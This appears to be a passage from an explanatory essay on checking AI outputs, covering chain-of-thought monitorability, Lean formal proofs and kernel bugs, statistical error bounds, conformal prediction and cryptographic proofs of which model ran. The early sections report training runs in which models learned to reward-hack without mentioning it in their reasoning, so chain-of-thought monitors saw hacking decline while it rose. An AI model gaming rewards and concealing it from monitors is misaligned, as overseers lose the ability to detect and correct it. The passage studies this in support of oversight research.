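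OpenAI's November study treats controllability and the ability to reason without a chain of thought as imperfect measures of monitorability. Both can rise as developers scale up their models, so OpenAI expects chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently reached a similar view. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

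### Training that makes chains less or more informative

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues described monitorability as fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. One such decision is whether to reward or penalise the content of the chain of thought. A developer who sees a model write about cheating on a task might lower the reward for chains of thought that mention cheating. An attempt that cheats without mentioning it still earns the full reward, so training makes such attempts more likely.

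Google measured this effect in a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the reward process could see the chain. According to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card, quoted by Cheng, the share of reward hacking cases that went unmentioned in the chain rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. Someone who monitored only the chains would have concluded that hacking was declining. In a comparable run where the reward process could not see the chain, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

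OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure directly to the chains of thought of its leading models. That removes one cause of the decline, but not those that come from pretraining or greater ability.

Training can also make chains more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain for carrying information about the model's own output. The standard measure of this, mutual information, is the average of

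ln( p(y | x, c) / p(y | x) ),

where x is the prompt, c the chain and y the output. If an output has a probability of 10% given the prompt alone and 90% once the chain is known, the chain contributes ln 9, or about 2.2. The reward involves no monitor and no labels for good or bad reasoning, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular overseer.

They and their colleagues tested the method on three models whose chains had become less monitorable through training. One had been trained to shorten its chains, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on artificial documents. The method improved monitorability in all three. In models without such damage, it made unsafe responses easier to predict from the chain. However, a chain can help predict an answer without revealing where the answer came from. In the opening example, the derivation of 40 makes the answer 40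 almost certain, so it would score well even though it omits the line that supplied the number.

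## Guarantees that come from checking the output

A chain of thought may leave out what decided the answer, but people can check some answers, such as the factors of 8,051, without it. A program called a proof assistant can check mathematical proofs written in a formal language, and whether it accepts a proof doesn't depend on who or what produced it.

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. AI wrote its 13 million lines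 in 11 days.

### A short theorem in Lean

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem zero_plus : ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n
  | 0     => rfl
  | k + 1 => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_plus k)
```

The first line is the statement that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. No number of tests could establish this, because there are infinitely many cases. It also isn't true by definition in Lean, which defines addition by two rules, a + 0 = a and a + (k + 1) = (a + k) + 1. The first rule covers adding zero on the right, but the theorem is about zero on the left.

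An untrusted model can supply the proof as follows:

1. A person writes the statement.
2. The model writes the other two lines. For n = 0, "rfl" means that both sides give the same result when Lean computes them. For n = k + 1, the proof takes the result for the previous number, 0 + k = k, and adds 1 to both sides.
3. Lean expands these lines into a proof term, which spells out every logical step.
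4. The kernel, the part of Lean that does the checking, works out which statement the proof term proves. It accepts the proof only if this is the statement the person wrote.

If the model had put "rfl" on the last line as well, Lean would have rejected the proof, because k is not a particular number and the computation gets stuck at 0 + k. The model could then try again any number of times. A kernel without bugs never accepts a wrong proof, so failed attempts don't make the accepted proof less reliable, as they might with an imperfect verifier.

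A Lean proof can contain the word "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that "sorry" closes any goal. However, Lean records its use, so a reader can check for it.

### What one still has to trust

An accepted proof shows that the statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided the kernel works properly. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how to list the axioms behind a theorem. The list should contain at most three axioms, which are that two statements are equal if each implies the other, that an element can be chosen from any non-empty collection, and that equivalent objects can be treated as equal. If the proof contains "sorry", the list includes a fourth.

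Nobody can rule out for certain that Lean's axioms contradict each other, though few mathematicians worry about this. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) restates the result that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly if the usual axioms of set theory remain so when one adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets.

Bugs in the kernel are a more practical worry. The Collatz conjecture is that, starting from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers with three times their value plus 1 always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the conjecture, which Lean accepted. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction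 and therefore any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. The version used was a week old and had a different bug, since fixed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers, and knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. A second checker can therefore catch errors that the first misses, but both can fail on the same proof, especially if someone builds it to exploit both.

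The third thing to trust is that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives this attempt at stating Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because a, b and c can all be 0. A false statement can't be proved, so a mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone typed the condition as "n > 3 and n < 3", no number would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of the theorem.

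Formal statements can also be long. Confirming that the classification of finite simple groups is stated correctly in Lean requires checking about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. Some Lean code doesn't state the result that readers might assume it proves. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that left out the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that the code included it.

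A tool called comparator guards against tampering. The user writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. The tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, runs the kernel on it, and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user also specifies which axioms the proof may use. The tool can't check whether the trusted statement expresses what the user meant.

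Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which they show is even harder than the halting problem. A valid formal proof of a correct formal statement is enough to establish that the theorem is true, despite the mismatch. But Lean's acceptance of that proof does not show whether the argument in the paper is sound.

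### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

To answer some yes-or-no questions about a long random string of bits, a computer has to look up bits in the string. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether an ordinary computer could ever need exponentially more lookups than a quantum computer. After T lookups, the probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T and with values between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if such a polynomial varies noticeably, at least one bit has a noticeable influence. A bit's influence is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips.

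If this is true, an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum computer on most strings. It repeatedly reads an influential bit and substitutes its value into the polynomial. When no influential bits are left, the polynomial is nearly constant, so its average is a good estimate of the probability.

In November 2026, Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved that some bit has an influence of at least

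(v/d)⁷,

where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree. Turturean works at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) and had built a research system there that ran many instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The system wrote down its first complete proof on the third day of a run. That version had an exponent of 22 instead of 7. Two improvements lowered it to 11 and then 7, and Lean accepted the proof each time.

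The bound is very cautious, because it has to hold for every polynomial. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Its variance is 0.0725 and its degree is 2, so by the theorem at least one bit has an influence of at least 8 × 10⁻¹¹. The fourth bit's influence is 0.25.

Lean checked the theorem about polynomials, but the conclusion about quantum computers also relies on earlier proofs, by Aaronson and Ambainis and by others, that Turturean did not formalise. Mathematicians have known those for years, so this is a small risk. Together they show that an ordinary computer needs at most

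(4T)⁸ ε⁻¹⁴ δ⁻⁸

looks to estimate the probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of strings. With T = 10 and both ε and δ at 0.1, that is about 7 × 10³⁴ looks. The theorem rules out an exponential advantage, but it doesn't provide a practical way to replace a quantum computer.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and experts had already worked through it. A 2019 attempt by people had turned out to contain an error. Four of those experts wrote up the new argument in four main steps in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). On the same day, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) gave a shorter proof in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, which needs only a special case of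 one of Turturean's inequalities. Given this evidence, the result is unlikely to be wrong.

Other theorems have had much less human scrutiny. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that when OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October, it had a Lean certificate, but apparently nobody had understood the proof yet. In November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis produced by Anthropic models. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the Lean code at 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line per second, without stopping, would take 201 days. For proofs of this size, people have to rely mainly on the kernel and on a careful reading of the theorem's statement.

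### Programs with proofs

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take around 10²² years. A proof can cover every input, but only for the properties written into the specification.

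Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and even then it doesn't cover speed or memory use.

Lean's own kernel has become an example of program verification. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that Lean gained in October 2026. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that whatever it accepts is free of contradictions. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by the developer Joachim Breitner. The kernel checks all 2.5 million lines of Lean's mathematical library in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

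This excludes programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, like the one behind the false Collatz proof, but not mistakes in the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code. The same bug is unlikely to exist in the Rust compiler too, so the developers had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. The proof about con-leche also assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel had to check that proof.

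kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* shows what can go wrong outside the verified part. Automated tests of lean-zip, a verified library for ZIP files, turned up a file of only 156 bytes that triggers a memory error. The file declares a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on, added a few bytes for bookkeeping. The sum was too large for 64 bits and wrapped around to 23, so the program reserved 23 bytes and was ready to read far more into them. The tests also found that lean-zip's own archive parser trusted the declared size without checking it, which lets an attacker crash the program. A proof that the right data come out doesn't limit how much memory a program may ask for.

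### Counting errors on a sample

Most answers have neither a formal proof nor a specification, so evaluators can only test the model on a sample of questions with known answers. If the model's true error rate is e, it gets all n independent questions right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 1% and n = 300, that is 4.9%. A model that answers 300 questions without a mistake therefore has an error rate of at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit at this confidence level is close to 3/n, so showing an error rate below one in a million would take about three million correct answers in a row.

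The test questions have to be a random sample from the same source as the questions the model will later receive. Results on 300 problems from a school algebra book don't support any conclusion about tax law, and a new version of the model has to be tested again from the beginning. Using the same test to choose among models also makes the result unreliable. If 20 models each have an error rate of 1% and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them gets a perfect score on a 300-question test is 63%.

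This is a probably approximately correct (PAC) bound. Here, "approximately correct" means that the error rate is at most 1%, and "probably" means that a misleading sample occurs at most 5% of the time.

In 2025, Hao Zeng and colleagues used a PAC bound to decide when a reasoning model may skip its reasoning. A model that uses less computation answers the questions on which it seems confident, and the reasoning model answers the rest. The confidence threshold is set using a calibration sample of questions. It is meant to keep the average loss, compared with always using the reasoning model, below a set tolerance at a chosen statistical confidence level.

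A standard inequality, Hoeffding's, gives an idea of the margin this takes. If a threshold fixed in advance costs 3 percentage points of accuracy on 1,000 calibration questions, the true loss is at most

3% + √(ln(1/0.05) / 2,000) ≈ 6.9%

with 95% confidence. The reasoning model's own mistakes come on top of that.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a guarantee, even when the score is poor. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied it to language models in 2024 by deleting doubtful claims from answers. With 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, the method works like this:

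1. The model answers the 99 questions, and people mark each claim in the answers as right or wrong.
2. A scoring method rates every claim, for instance by how often the model repeats it when asked again.
3. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cutoff above which all claims are right.
4. The developer sorts the 99 cutoffs and picks the 90th smallest.
5. From every new answer, the system deletes all claims that score no higher than this cutoff.

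The new answer also has a lowest safe cutoff, but it is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, this cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case everything left in the answer is right. For n calibration questions and an allowed failure rate α, the cutoff to use is the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

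A bad scoring method doesn't break the guarantee, but it forces the system to delete more. An empty answer counts as free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto reached correctness levels of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

Filtering the steps of a chain of reasoning requires an extra rule, because a true step is of little use if the system has deleted a step it depends on. Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) therefore keep a step only if they also keep the steps that support it. On mathematical problems, they achieved 90% correctness by this stricter standard while retaining at least 80% of the claims.

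The 90% is an average over all questions, so the model can be right less often on hard ones. For example, a model that is always right on the easy 80% of questions and right half the time on the rest averages 90%. The guarantee also no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions from those in the calibration set.

### Models trained to prove their answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train models that prove each answer to a fixed verifier. They call these self-proving models. Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 240 and 46, the model answers 2 and adds the numbers 47 and −9. The verifier confirms that 2 divides both 240 and 46, and that

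47 × 46 − 9 × 240 = 2.

In the equation 47 × 46 − 9 × 240 = 2, any number that divides both 46 and 240 also divides the left side, and therefore 2, so no common divisor can be larger than 2. A verifier can check this with a few multiplications and no answer key. By contrast, the program that scored R1-Zero's mathematics needed known solutions, which aren't available for a user's new question.

A verifier is sound if, for every input, no model can get it to accept a wrong answer, except perhaps with a tiny probability. Soundness is a property of the verifier, so it holds however badly the model was trained. A separate property is that the model produces a right answer with an acceptable proof for most inputs. This is an average over a particular source of inputs, and it depends on the training.

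After training on examples of accepted proofs, a small transformer proved 60.3% of its answers. Reinforcement learning with the verifier's feedback raised this to 78.3%, and training on proofs with the intermediate steps written out reached 96%. At all three stages, no wrong answer could pass the verifier, so a user whose question falls in the remaining 4% gets no proof but isn't misled.

### Proving which model ran

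Cryptography can verify whether a company used the model it advertises. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights that it can't change later. With each answer, it sends a short proof that these weights give this output for the user's prompt, without revealing the weights.

Generating a cryptographic proof that a model produced a given output takes much longer than running the model. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues needed just under 15 minutes to generate such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, although running the model over the same text takes seconds at most. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. In 2025, a system called zkGPT took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model with about a hundredth as many weights. TOPLOC, a method from the same year that needs less computation, stores only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, but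 the checker must have the weights and run the model again.

None of these methods checks whether the answer is true. If a model writes that 8,051 is prime, the company can prove that the model wrote it, even though 8,051 is 83 × 97.

### Whether false answers are inevitable

Some researchers have argued that language models must produce some falsehoods, or "hallucinations". Ziwei Xu and colleagues offered a proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They represent the truth as a function f that assigns the correct output to every prompt, and they define a model as hallucinating if its output differs from f's for at least one prompt.

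The proof uses a diagonal argument, like Turing's for the halting problem. Suppose a computer can list all the models in some class as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and all possible prompts as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Define f(s₁) as something other than h₁'s answer, f(s₂) as something other than the answers of h₁ and h₂, and so on. Every model then disagrees with f from its own position in the list onwards, so h₅ disagrees on s₅ and every later prompt.

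The mathematics is correct, but f is an artificial function built to contradict the models. For any particular computable f, some program gets every prompt right, but it isn't in the list that the proof started from. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever f has a proper answer, though most people wouldn't call that a hallucination.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes a more realistic argument about base models, which have learned to imitate text but haven't been trained further. It shows that if a model generates few false statements, the probabilities it assigns to statements could also be used to classify them as true or false with few errors. So if telling true from false is hard, generating only true statements must be hard too. The rate of false output is at least about twice the error rate of that classification, minus some correction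 terms.

Birthdays are a good example because they can't be worked out from a pattern. The share of birthdays that occur only once in the training data is a good estimate of the share that don't occur at all. If 20% occur only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This result depends on the model's probabilities roughly matching the frequencies in its training data and on the model usually giving a date.

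Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain. A system that answers questions using a calculator and a small database of facts, and says "I don't know" to everything else, never states a falsehood. Neither does a system that returns a theorem only after Lean has accepted a proof, leaving aside bugs and misstated theorems. Such systems leave many questions unanswered.

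"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the usual benchmarks encourage guessing because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a wrong guess scores no worse than not answering. The paper suggests telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t = 0.75, the deduction is 3 points. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than the 0 it would get for not answering only if p is above 0.75. To apply this rule, the model has to estimate p accurately, which it may not be able to do.

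### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in theoretical physics. Most would take a world expert about a day or less to solve, and each has a numerical answer that is practically impossible to guess. With web search and the ability to run programs, GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46.

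Astra's score was lower at first because the graders had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of those answers turned out to be right. The graders also found that two questions had left a convention open, so they accepted more than one answer.

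Each agent ran only once. By the same reasoning as for the 300 flawless answers, 49 correct answers out of 50 let us conclude with 95% confidence that Astra's error rate is below about 9% on problems like these. The problems were chosen because they have a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that such a calculation comes late in a research project, after someone has built a theory and decided which question to answer with it.

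*PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, notes that a matching number doesn't establish that an analytical argument is valid.

A physicist who uses a model for new research has no answer key, and some of the mistakes in TheoPhysEval would be hard to spot without one. In one problem, Opus used the starting data from a relevant paper, which differed from the data in the question. Asking a second model may not help, because two models can make the same mistake. One problem concerned black holes in four dimensions, and the closest published paper had solved a similar problem in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model GLM 5.3 both used the paper's formulas without adapting them.
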